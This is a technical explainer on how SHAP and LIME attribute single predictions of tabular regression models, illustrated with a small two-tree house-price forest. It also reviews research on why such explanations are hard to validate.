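# SHAP and LIME for tabular regression models: how they explain single predictions, and why their explanations are hard to validate

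## What does it mean to explain one prediction of a regression model?

SHAP and LIME explain single predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one row of data, either method returns a number for each feature (input column). This number is the feature's attribution, and users read it as the feature's share of the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around the row and takes the attributions from that linear model. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) computes attributions with Shapley values, a game-theoretic rule for dividing a payoff among players. Both methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied after training and don't change the model.

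### Random forests, and a very small one

In tabular regression, each row of a table is one case, and the model predicts a number for each row, such as a price. A regression tree splits the training rows on one feature at a time, such as whether floor area is above or below 120 square metres, until every row is in a final group, called a leaf. Its prediction for a new row is the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf.

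One tree gives only a crude approximation to a smooth relationship, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. Leo Breiman's remedy was the random forest: grow many deep trees, each on its own random sample of the training rows, and average their predictions. For T trees,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

where f_t(x) is the prediction of tree t for row x. A widely used R package grows 500 trees by default, according to *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015). Since each tree is constant within a leaf, the whole forest is constant in patches, with a jump wherever some tree has a split. Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, treat these jumps as a defect and smooth them away. For explanation they have another consequence: a small change to a feature usually leaves the prediction exactly where it was, and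 now and then moves it a lot.

Tree models, such as forests and boosted trees, were long the standard choice for tabular data. Pretrained "tabular foundation models" now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium benchmarks, according to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). But a small forest is still useful for studying explanations, because anyone can inspect it and see what it does.

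One example is a forest of two decision trees that predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. Tree 1 splits houses by size, then splits only the large ones by age. Tree 2 splits houses by age alone.

| House | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, new | 400 | 320 | 360 |
| large, old | 300 | 240 | 270 |
| small, new | 200 | 320 | 260 |
| small, old | 200 | 240 | 220 |

The four kinds of house are equally common, so the average prediction is 277.5. We want to explain the forest's prediction of 360 for a large, new house.

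A reader can understand a model that fits in a four-line table without SHAP or LIME. For a model with 500 deep trees and thirty features, the table would be too long to read.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over the whole data set, and a local explanation concerns one prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Globally, the forest predicts an average price of 315 for large houses and 240 for small ones, a difference of 75. It predicts an average of 310 for new houses and 245 for old ones, a difference of 65. Neither difference holds for any actual house. Newness, for example, adds 90 to the predicted price of a large house and 40 to that of a small one. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Interactions cause much of the difficulty in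 explaining single predictions.

### Units and reference values

Much of the early work on explaining model predictions dealt with classifiers. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain what changes when the output is a quantity and advise against applying classification methods unchanged.

A regression model's attributions can be in the same units as its prediction. A classifier's raw score is abstract, so people mostly use its attributions to rank features. When a model predicts a house's price in dollars, a seller can compare an attribution in dollars with the cost of a new roof. For this to work, the attributions must add up to the amount they explain. Letzgus and colleagues call this property conservation, and it is called local accuracy in the SHAP literature. They point out that conservation isn't sufficient, because anyone can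 rescale a set of scores until the total is right, and the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed.

The other change is in what the prediction is compared with. A classifier's decision threshold is a natural reference for explaining why it answered "cat" rather than "no cat", but a predicted price has no such threshold. Asking why a model predicted 360 is therefore incomplete without a reference value, which Letzgus and colleagues argue the user should supply as part of the question. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the selling price. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit. If the seller would not have sold below 1,000, however, that becomes the reference, and the first bidder deserves all the credit because the second would not have bought even at that price. Recasting the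 problem as classifying whether the price exceeded 1,000 doesn't help, because many different price functions cross 1,000 at the same point and disagree everywhere else. *XpertAI* (2024), a later method for regression, gives a similar result, with different features becoming much more important when the reference value is close to the prediction.

The house forest shows the same dependence:

- Against a large, old house (270), the gap is 90, and all of it belongs to age, the only feature that differs.
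- Against a small, new house (260), the gap is 100, and all of it belongs to size.
- Against a small, old house (220), the gap is 140, and the split depends on the order of the changes. Changing size first gives 50 to size and 90 to age. Changing age first gives 40 to age and 100 to size.
- Against the average prediction (277.5), the gap is 82.5, and no house in the example has that price.

Every line correctly describes the forest. The last comparison is the common one in practice, because SHAP usually starts from an average, but it is also the hardest to picture. Choosing a reference value still leaves open which row or rows to start from. In a larger model, many different rows can have the same predicted price, and Letzgus and colleagues warn that starting from just one of them can bias the explanation.

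Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every additive attribution method has a reference, stated or not. They think it is correct for an attribution to change with the reference, and they fault researchers who omit the reference or present one attribution as canonical. That seems right, but it leaves a burden on users who accepted a software default and never chose a reference.

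### Contribution and sensitivity

A contribution relative to a reference is easy to mistake for a sensitivity, the response of the prediction to a small change. A linear model keeps the two apart neatly. If w is the weight of a feature, x its value and x̃ its reference value, then the feature's contribution is

$$R = w\,(x - \tilde{x})$$

and its sensitivity is just w. Say each square metre adds 1.5 thousand dollars, and the house has 160 square metres against a reference of 120. The contribution of floor area is 60 thousand dollars; the sensitivity is 1.5 thousand dollars per square metre. Against a reference house of 160 square metres the contribution drops to zero and the sensitivity stays put.

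In a forest, a feature can have a large attribution even when the prediction isn't sensitive to small changes in it. If "large" means more than 120 square metres, adding one square metre to a house of 160 doesn't change the prediction, so the sensitivity to size is zero. Yet size contributes 100 to the prediction relative to a small, new house. Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that interpret an attribution φ as the change in the prediction from one more unit of the feature. No standard attribution method supports that interpretation without strong extra assumptions.

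Higgs and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of score can differ. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, and scored its inputs with several explanation methods at 500 points. Scores from a sensitivity method had almost no correlation with scores from methods that weight the sensitivity by the size of the input (between −0.08 and 0.02). The team also used the known equations to derive a reference explanation for each family of methods. Each family's scores clustered with its own reference, so the disagreement came mostly from the methods computing different quantities, and much less from errors in computing them.

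### Three meanings of "is the explanation right?"

Suppose a program reports one number for a house's size and one for its age, and the seller wants to know whether the numbers are right. The seller could be asking whether the program accurately computed the quantity it is designed to compute, whether that quantity describes the model behaviour the seller cares about, or whether the model describes the housing market. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

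Users can often check whether attributions were computed accurately. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 15 or 20 features for a general model, so programs often sample combinations instead. A user can estimate the sampling error by running the program again with many more samples. The house forest has only four combinations, so a user can calculate its Shapley values by hand. Checking that the attributions add up to the gap of 82.5 is a much weaker test, because a program would pass whether it assigned 80 to size and 2.5 to age or the reverse.

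An explanation of a prediction can be correct even if the model is wrong about the world. If the new houses in the training data stood mostly in better districts, and the table had no column for district, the forest would attribute to newness money that buyers paid for location. Its prediction would still drop by 90 from a large, new house to a large, old one. A correct explanation should report that drop, and an expert who sees it may well find the flaw in the model.

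Researchers often don't make this distinction. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them used the explanations as evidence about the data, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. The paper then tested, on simulated data with known relationships, whether the attributions recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. On average they often did, but there was a long tail of bad cases, even among models that predicted well. The main cause in the data was correlation between features. Another cause was the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features, so an explanation of one may not hold for another.

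Accurate predictions did not guarantee explanations consistent with the physics in the Lorenz-63 experiment either. The network's forecasts were nearly perfect (R² = 0.9999), but Higgs and colleagues found that its explanations could depart furthest from the physics in the regions where it forecast best.

Lay people also draw conclusions about the world from explanations of a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, told 93 participants about Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some also read that an AI system had predicted a low salary for him, and some of those read explanations too, such as that the prediction would have been higher had Tom owned an office plant. Participants who read the explanations were readier to recommend the corresponding action than those who saw only the prediction. They did not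 rate the features as significantly better predictors, so the explanations seem to have changed their causal beliefs in particular. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations weakened the effect. The explanations were "what ifs" rather than attributions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to SHAP and LIME. Explanations can mislead people even when they describe the model correctly. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), 200 people judged statements about such explanations. The more comprehensible the stated information was, the more readily they misread what the explanation had left unspecified.

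### Faithfulness and plausibility

The remaining question is whether the numbers describe the model, which is a question of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose an explainer attributed the prediction for the large, new house entirely to size and not at all to age. An estate agent who believes that size drives prices might find this convincing. But the forest would predict a price 90 lower if the house were old, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect this may be the worst combination when someone acts on the explanation, as a judge might with a prediction of reoffending.

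Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human approval, since people who could judge an explanation against the model would already understand the model. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a text classifier whose explainer highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words are highlighted, and would do better at their task while learning nothing about how the classifier works.

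There is little reason to trust approval of an explanation more when it comes from experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with either SHAP or an inherently interpretable model, and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The researchers had planted errors in the data, including a false spike at age 38 caused by badly filled-in missing values. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the spike.

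It is unclear what "reasoning process" means for a forest. A single tree with four leaves, at 360, 270, 260 and 220, makes the same predictions as the two-tree forest for every house. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests assume that models with the same predictions also reason the same way, which would require a faithful method to explain both models identically. Someone who wants to know what a model does will accept that assumption, but it may not suit someone debugging the individual trees. Other tests assume that features contribute independently of one another, which is false for the house forest because newness adds 90 or 40 to the prediction depending on size. Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions as ones researchers rely on in practice, without endorsing them. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes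 faithfulness as an open validation problem for language models, in which researchers use different proxies and reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

A forest is easier to examine than a language model, because anyone can run it on any row and see exactly what changes. Even so, a short list of numbers cannot be perfectly faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, not as a yes or no. In the house forest, the small, old house is predicted at 220. Adding 50 for size and 40 for newness gives 310, but the forest predicts 360 for the large, new house. The missing 50 belongs to size and newness together, and a method that reports one number per feature has to leave it out or divide it by some rule.

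## How does LIME produce an explanation?

LIME uses regression to divide the 50 that comes from size and newness together. It fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the original model's predictions for thousands of made-up rows, giving more weight to rows that resemble the one being explained. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

### The general objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define an explanation of the model f at row x as the simple model g that minimises

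$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates they use a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over sampled rows z, D is a distance, and σ is the bandwidth. The surrogate takes z′ as input, which encodes z as zeros and ones. For text, each entry of z′ records whether a word from the original document is still present. The penalty allows the surrogate at most K features. Ribeiro and colleagues choose these features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit by ordinary least squares.

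The objective does not guarantee that a faithful g exists. If the model is far from linear even close to x, no linear surrogate will approximate it well. The objective also does not specify how to draw the samples, how wide "near" should be, or what a zero or a one means for a number such as floor area, which can't be absent in the way a word can. LIME's software has a default for each of these, and the defaults greatly affect the explanation.

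### The default algorithm for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for continuous features:

1. Split each feature's training values at the quartiles. This makes four bins with a quarter of the rows in each. Record the mean and standard deviation of the values in every bin.
2. Make up 5,000 rows. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
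3. Run the model on every made-up row.
4. Replace each value by an indicator: 1 if it lies in the same bin as the explained row's value, 0 if not.
5. Give each made-up row the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features whose bins differ from the explained row's and ν is the bandwidth.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the predictions, with the indicators as inputs, by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients).

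The ridge penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a reasonable bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg found the results indistinguishable from those of ordinary least squares, and saw the coefficients shrink only when they raised the penalty from 1 to 1,000. Categorical features, such as district, are simpler. According to its documentation, LIME draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data and sets the indicator to 1 if the category matches the row being explained. By default, the software reports at most ten features, so at least twenty columns in a thirty-column table get no coefficient.

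Because step 2 treats each feature separately, the made-up rows don't preserve the correlations in the data. If large houses always have many rooms, LIME will still make up large houses with one room and use the forest's predicted prices for them. In step 5, the weight depends on how many bins differ, not on how far apart the values are, so a house just across a bin edge counts as no closer than one at the far end of the range.

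Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features, but the documentation and source code of the *lime tabular* module give 0.75√d, which is somewhat narrower. For thirty features, the two values are 4.7 and 4.1.

LIME's surrogate is local mainly in the sense that its indicators are defined relative to the explained row. Neither the samples nor their weights are very local. Under the software's default, even a sample that differs from the row in all d bins gets a weight of exp(−d/(1.125d)) = 0.41, however many features there are. With thirty features and four bins each, a typical sample differs from the row in 22 or 23 features, and the chance that any of 5,000 random samples matches the row in every bin is less than one in a hundred trillion.

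### Switching the bins off

Users can turn discretization off, which changes what the attribution means. According to the source code, LIME then draws each feature from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and standard deviation. The samples therefore cluster around the average row, not the explained one, unless the user also sets an option to sample around the explained row. The surrogate's inputs are the feature values divided by their standard deviations, so its coefficient for floor area is a slope, in dollars per standard deviation of area. With bins, the coefficient is the difference in predicted price between an area in the explained row's bin and an area in any other bin.

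LIME's slope for a feature is closer to a sensitivity than to a contribution, which can be sensible to report for a smooth model. A forest's predictions change only in jumps, so its exact sensitivity is almost always zero. The slope instead summarises the jumps that the samples happen to cross, and it changes with how widely the samples are spread. Two LIME reports on the same forest are comparable only if they used the same spread.

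### What the coefficients converge to

With bins on, the coefficients can be worked out in advance. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j settles at

$$\beta_j = c^{-d}\left\{-\frac{pc}{pc-1}\,E[\pi f(x)] + \frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,E[\pi z_j f(x)]\right\}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

Here p is the number of bins per feature, x is now a randomly sampled row, π is its weight, z_j is its indicator for feature j, and E is the average over all possible samples. The proof starts from the textbook solution of weighted least squares, which is built from averages over independent samples. Each average converges, and the matrix in the solution can be inverted explicitly because LIME samples the features independently. The theorem assumes that the model's predictions are bounded and that the explained row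 lies within the range of the training data. It does not account for the ridge penalty or feature selection.

The formula looks worse than it is. Since the weight is a product with one factor per feature, it simplifies to

$$\beta_j = (\text{weighted mean prediction in the row's bin}) - (\text{weighted mean prediction in the other bins})$$

When the bandwidth is very large, every sample has weight 1, and the result is

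$$\beta_j \to \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(E[f(x)\mid \text{row's bin for } j] - E[f(x)]\Bigr)$$

The default bandwidth is often close to this limit. With thirty features, it raises the weighted share of samples that fall in the row's bin for any one feature only from 25% to 25.6%.

The theorem's guarantee requires an unrealistic number of samples, more than a billion even with two features and two bins. But in experiments with 10 and 20 features, the coefficients that LIME computed from 5,000 samples were close to the values the formula predicts.

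### LIME on the house forest

For trees and forests, Garreau and von Luxburg give a closed form. Overlay the splits of all the trees and the edges of all the bins, so that the forest has a single value f(A) on each rectangle A. Let I(A) be the share of samples in A's box of bins that fall in A, and k(A) the number of features for which A lies in a different bin from the explained row. Then

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{(pc)^{d-1}}\left[\sum_{A \text{ in row's bin for } j} f(A)\,I(A)\,e^{-k(A)/(2\nu^2)} \;-\; \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{A \text{ in other bins}} f(A)\,I(A)\,e^{-(k(A)-1)/(2\nu^2)}\right]$$

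If each feature in the house forest has two bins, with edges exactly where the trees split, every I(A) is 1. With two features, Garreau and von Luxburg's bandwidth gives ν² = 1.5. A house that differs from the large, new one in one feature then has weight e^(−1/3) = 0.717, and a house that differs in both features has weight 0.513. The factor pc is 1.717.

$$\beta_{\text{size}} = \frac{360 + 0.717 \times 270 - 260 - 0.717 \times 220}{1.717} = 79.1$$

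$$\beta_{\text{age}} = \frac{360 + 0.717 \times 260 - 270 - 0.717 \times 220}{1.717} = 69.1$$

The surrogate's intercept is 203.0, and its predictions compare with the forest's as follows.

| House | Weight | Forest | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, new | 1 | 360 | 351.3 |
| large, old | 0.717 | 270 | 282.2 |
| small, new | 0.717 | 260 | 272.2 |
| small, old | 0.513 | 220 | 203.0 |

Large size adds 100 to the forest's predicted price for a new house and 50 for an old one. LIME's coefficient for size, 79.1, is an average of the two with 58% of the weight on new houses. Compared with a small, old house, size alone adds 50, newness alone adds 40, and having both adds a further 50. LIME adds 29.1 to each feature's separate effect to account for this joint effect, a total of 58.3 instead of 50. The surrogate's intercept is 203.0, while the forest predicts 220 for the small, old house. This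 lower starting point more than offsets the excess, leaving the surrogate 8.7 below the prediction being explained.

The numbers for size and age depend on the bandwidth. The software's default (ν² = 1.125) gives 80.5 and 70.5, and the surrogate predicts 352.4. As the bandwidth grows, the local explanation turns into a global one, and a very large bandwidth gives 75 and 65, exactly the global differences.

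As the bandwidth shrinks toward zero, the formula's coefficients approach 100 and 90, the changes from switching one feature at a time. Garreau and von Luxburg report that the software's coefficients fall to zero instead. This happens because the ridge penalty outweighs the data once every sample outside the row's box has almost no weight.

### What follows for other models

Garreau and von Luxburg derive several general properties from their formula. One is that the coefficients are linear in the model, so LIME's explanation of a forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. In the house forest, Tree 1 has coefficients of 158.3 for size and 58.3 for age, and Tree 2 has 0 and 80. Their averages, 79.1 and 69.1, match the forest's coefficients.

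Tree 2 doesn't use size, so LIME gives size a weight of zero. Apart from sampling noise, the same is true of any unused feature in any bounded model, even if the feature is strongly correlated with one the model uses, because LIME samples features independently. Independent sampling has this advantage even though it produces unrealistic houses, such as one-room mansions.

For a linear model, each attribution is proportional to the model's own coefficient λ_j:

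$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of the feature in the row's bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\bigr)$$

A user who knows the model is linear can therefore recover its weights from LIME's output and the bins. The bandwidth drops out altogether.

A drawback of binning is that all rows in the same bins get the same explanation. Suppose one size bin runs from 100 to 140 square metres and the trees split at 120. The forest treats a house of 115 square metres as small and one of 125 as large, but LIME reports the same coefficients for both. Houses of 139 and 141 square metres may get quite different coefficients, although the forest treats them alike.

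LIME therefore lacks local accuracy, so its numbers can fail to add up to the prediction even when the code has no bug. The surrogate has a single value for the whole box, which can't equal the prediction for every row there unless the model is constant in the box. The house forest is constant in each box, but the surrogate still misses by 8.7 because of the interaction. More samples don't help with either problem.

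### Credit where the model is flat

LIME can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect anywhere near the explained row. For example, Tree 1 on its own predicts 200 for every small house, regardless of age. When LIME explains this tree's prediction for a small, new house, it still gives newness an attribution of +41.7, because newness adds 100 to the predicted price of large houses, and large houses have 42% of the weight.

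Garreau and von Luxburg show the same artefact on a larger scale. They trained a regression tree on a surface that was flat except for one bump, then used LIME at one point near the bump and two points far from it. The distant points shared a bin with the bump along the first feature, and that feature's coefficient stayed high at both points. This happens because LIME measures distance by counting the features whose bins differ, so a distant point counts as close to the bump if it shares bins with it along enough features.

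They do not consider this behaviour desirable, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the explanation is local. They expect it to be less visible with many features, because such alignments are then rarer, and suggest that a distance based on the actual values might reduce it.

### Attributions that vanish or change sign

Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model's prediction for a point near the middle of the training data. The model had ten features, and the data was spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins per feature, but all of them dropped to nearly zero with five bins, for the same model, data and point.

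The linear formula shows why the number of bins affects the attribution. Suppose floor areas are spread evenly from 40 to 240 square metres, and each square metre adds 1.5 thousand dollars to the prediction. With four bins, a house of 150 square metres falls in the third, whose mean is 165. The other bins' means average 131.7, so the attribution is 1.5 × 33.3 = 50 thousand dollars. With five bins, the house falls in the middle one, whose mean is 140. The other four means also average 140, so the attribution is zero. Both differ from the floor area's actual contribution relative to the average house, which is 1.5 × (150 − 140) = 15 thousand dollars.

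The default of four bins avoids this problem when the values are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed, as floor areas tend to be. If the mean floor areas in the four bins are 60, 80, 100 and 160 square metres, every house in the third bin gets an attribution of zero for floor area, however much each square metre adds to the predicted price. With four bins, even when the values are symmetric, two houses of nearly the same size can get opposite attributions. A house of 139 square metres falls in the second bin and gets −50, while one of 141 falls in the third and gets +50, although their predicted prices differ by only 3.

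For models with interactions, the bandwidth can also reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth for a kernel regressor (a smooth model that predicts from similarity to training rows) on wine data, and at least one feature's coefficient was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. Suppose large size added 20 to the price of new houses and took 30 off the price of old ones. For a large, new house, the formula gives size a coefficient of −5 at a very large bandwidth and nearly +20 at a very small one. The sign changes at ν² = 1.23, which is between the two published versions of the default.

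*Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), found that a particular bandwidth could make LIME give an important feature an attribution of zero, even in a linear model. That result applies to a simplified LIME that weights samples by ordinary distance, not to the default version, where a linear model's attributions don't depend on the bandwidth. In their later paper, they recommend keeping the bandwidth large, which avoids the erratic region but makes the explanation less local.

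### Sampling noise

These problems would remain even with infinitely many samples, and with a finite number the coefficients also vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise because it weights the samples. How robust it is depends on how much of the model the surrogate fails to fit, since the unfitted part makes the coefficients differ from one random sample to another.

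The surrogate leaves little of the house forest's output unexplained, with a weighted R² of about 0.95. With 5,000 samples, the attribution of 79.1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs. With 50 samples it would be about 3.5, since noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Much more is left unexplained when a forest has thirty features and the bins don't line up with its splits. Feature selection then makes the noise more noticeable, because a slight change in two similar coefficients can decide which feature appears in the explanation.

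In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) compared the top five features from repeated LIME runs on random forest classifiers for four tabular data sets, with 500 calls to the model per explanation. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. LIME scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so a typical pair of runs differed by roughly one feature.

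LIME's explanation depends on where the samples come from as well as how many there are. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data from a decision tree with six leaves. The first three of eight features decided which leaf a row fell in, and within each leaf a different set of three features decided the row's class. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per leaf. On several leaves, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the leaves and missed the ones that decided the class locally. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one of these leaves, LIME found the right three. Drawing more samples from the wider distribution would have made LIME's results more consistent without correcting them.

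### Repairs

Reducing the bandwidth alone fails to make LIME more local, because LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards. At a narrow bandwidth, nearly all the weight sits on the explained row, leaving too little on the other samples to estimate the surrogate's coefficients. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest classifier with binning turned off and a bandwidth of 0.1, and every coefficient was zero.

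Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, draws samples at the desired distance from the start and weights them equally. As that distance shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, its exact sensitivity to each feature. For a small neural network, s-LIME raised the surrogate fit from 0.72 to 0.97 on one tabular data set and from 0.31 to 0.79 on another. For random forests, the fit rose only from 0.58 to 0.62 on the first data set and stayed at 0.30 on the second. A forest's gradient is zero at almost any row, so s-LIME correctly reports coefficients of zero when the samples are close enough. Gaudel and colleagues call such explanations useless and advise using a wider neighbourhood or explaining the prediction with rules.

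Other variants change other parts of the procedure. Gaudel and colleagues and Chugh and colleagues describe these among them:

| Variant | What it changes | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| OptiLIME (2020) | chooses the bandwidth by trading surrogate fit against stability | arbitrary bandwidth |
| DLIME (2021) | replaces random samples with a cluster of training rows | variation between runs |
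| BayLIME (2021) | adds prior beliefs about the attributions | variation between runs |
| BayesLIME (2021) | gives each attribution an interval, and samples where the surrogate's predictions are least certain | unreported noise |
| GLIME (2023) | builds the weights into the sampling | slow convergence |
| Tilia (2025) | uses a shallow decision tree as the surrogate | interactions |
| EAGLE (2026) | picks the samples expected to teach it most about the coefficients | wasted calls to the model |

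The Bayesian variants treat the coefficients as uncertain and update them with each new sample. An interval such as 79.1 ± 0.7 shows uncertainty that 79.1 alone does not, but it covers only sampling noise. For the 150-square-metre house with five bins, a Bayesian surrogate on the same indicators would estimate a coefficient of zero with a narrow interval around it.

Chugh and colleagues' EAGLE is the newest of these. At each step it considers 1,000 candidate samples and scores each one by its weight times the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients in that direction. BayesLIME ignores a candidate's distance from the explained row when it chooses samples, so it can query the model on rows that have little weight in the fit. On the four tabular data sets, EAGLE's top-five lists scored between 0.78 and 0.82, ahead of plain LIME on all four, though Tilia did better on one. The accompanying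 proof assumes that the model's output is linear apart from random noise, but a forest's departures from a straight line are systematic, not random.

Some of the other scores are hard to believe. DLIME, where the D stands for "deterministic", was the least stable method on all four data sets, and GLIME, which was designed for stability, scored worse than plain LIME. These results may be due more to how the methods were set up than to their design.

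The comparison also gave every method the same number of calls to the model, but their running times differed. On one data set, EAGLE took about 8 seconds per explanation and LIME about 0.1. At its measured speed, LIME could draw about 40,000 samples in 8 seconds, which would cut its noise to about a ninth. Choosing samples carefully makes sense when each call to the model is slow or costs money. For a forest on the user's own computer, drawing more samples is easier.

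## How does SHAP produce an explanation?

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a fixed amount among the features. For the large, new house, the amount is 82.5, the gap between the forest's prediction of 360 and its average prediction of 277.5. SHAP's attributions always add up to the whole gap, whereas LIME's surrogate misses the forest's prediction for this house by 8.7.

### From payoffs to features

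Suppose several players earn a payoff together, and we know what every coalition (subset of the players) would have earned without the others. How should they share the money? In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed conditions for a fair division. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, restate them as four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole payoff.
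- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four. With d players, player i receives

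$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all players, |S| is the number of players in coalition S, and v(S) is what that coalition earns.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to classifiers by treating the feature values as players. A coalition is a set of features whose values are known, and the value function v gives the expected prediction given only those values. They wanted to fix a flaw in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so the earlier methods gave both inputs zero. The Shapley values are 1/8 each, which add up to the difference between the output and its average of 3/4.

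Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They also pointed out that LIME and five other existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature.

### SHAP on the house forest

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features with values from the background data, regardless of the values of the known features. If the background data contains equal numbers of the four kinds of house, the value function for the large, new house is as follows.

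| Known features | Houses to average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 277.5 |
| size | large, new and large, old | 315 |
| age | large, new and small, new | 310 |
| both | large, new | 360 |

The factor in front of the brackets in Shapley's formula is the fraction of feature orders in which the members of S, and no other features, come before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average effect over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features there are two orders. If size comes first, it raises the value by 37.5 and age then adds 45. If age comes first, it adds 32.5 and size then adds 50.

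$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \frac{37.5 + 50}{2} = 43.75 \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{45 + 32.5}{2} = 38.75$$

The attributions sum to 82.5, as they should. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that this calculation divides every interaction equally among the features involved. Size alone contributes 37.5 and age alone 32.5. The remaining 12.5 comes from their interaction, so each feature receives another 6.25. The interaction was 50 in the comparison with a small, old house. It is a quarter of that here because only a quarter of the background houses are both small and old.

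The same attributions come from explaining the prediction against each background house separately and then averaging:

| Compared with | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|
| large, new (360) | 0 | 0 |
| large, old (270) | 0 | 90 |
| small, new (260) | 100 | 0 |
| small, old (220) | 75 | 65 |
| average | 43.75 | 38.75 |

An attribution of 43.75 for size is thus a mixture of four answers, none of which is 43.75.

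### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution does not fall.

Missingness in this form has little effect on explanations of tabular data, because every feature in a complete table is present. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) use a stronger version, in which a feature gets an attribution of zero if it never changes the value function. Whether a feature the model doesn't use meets that condition depends on the value function.

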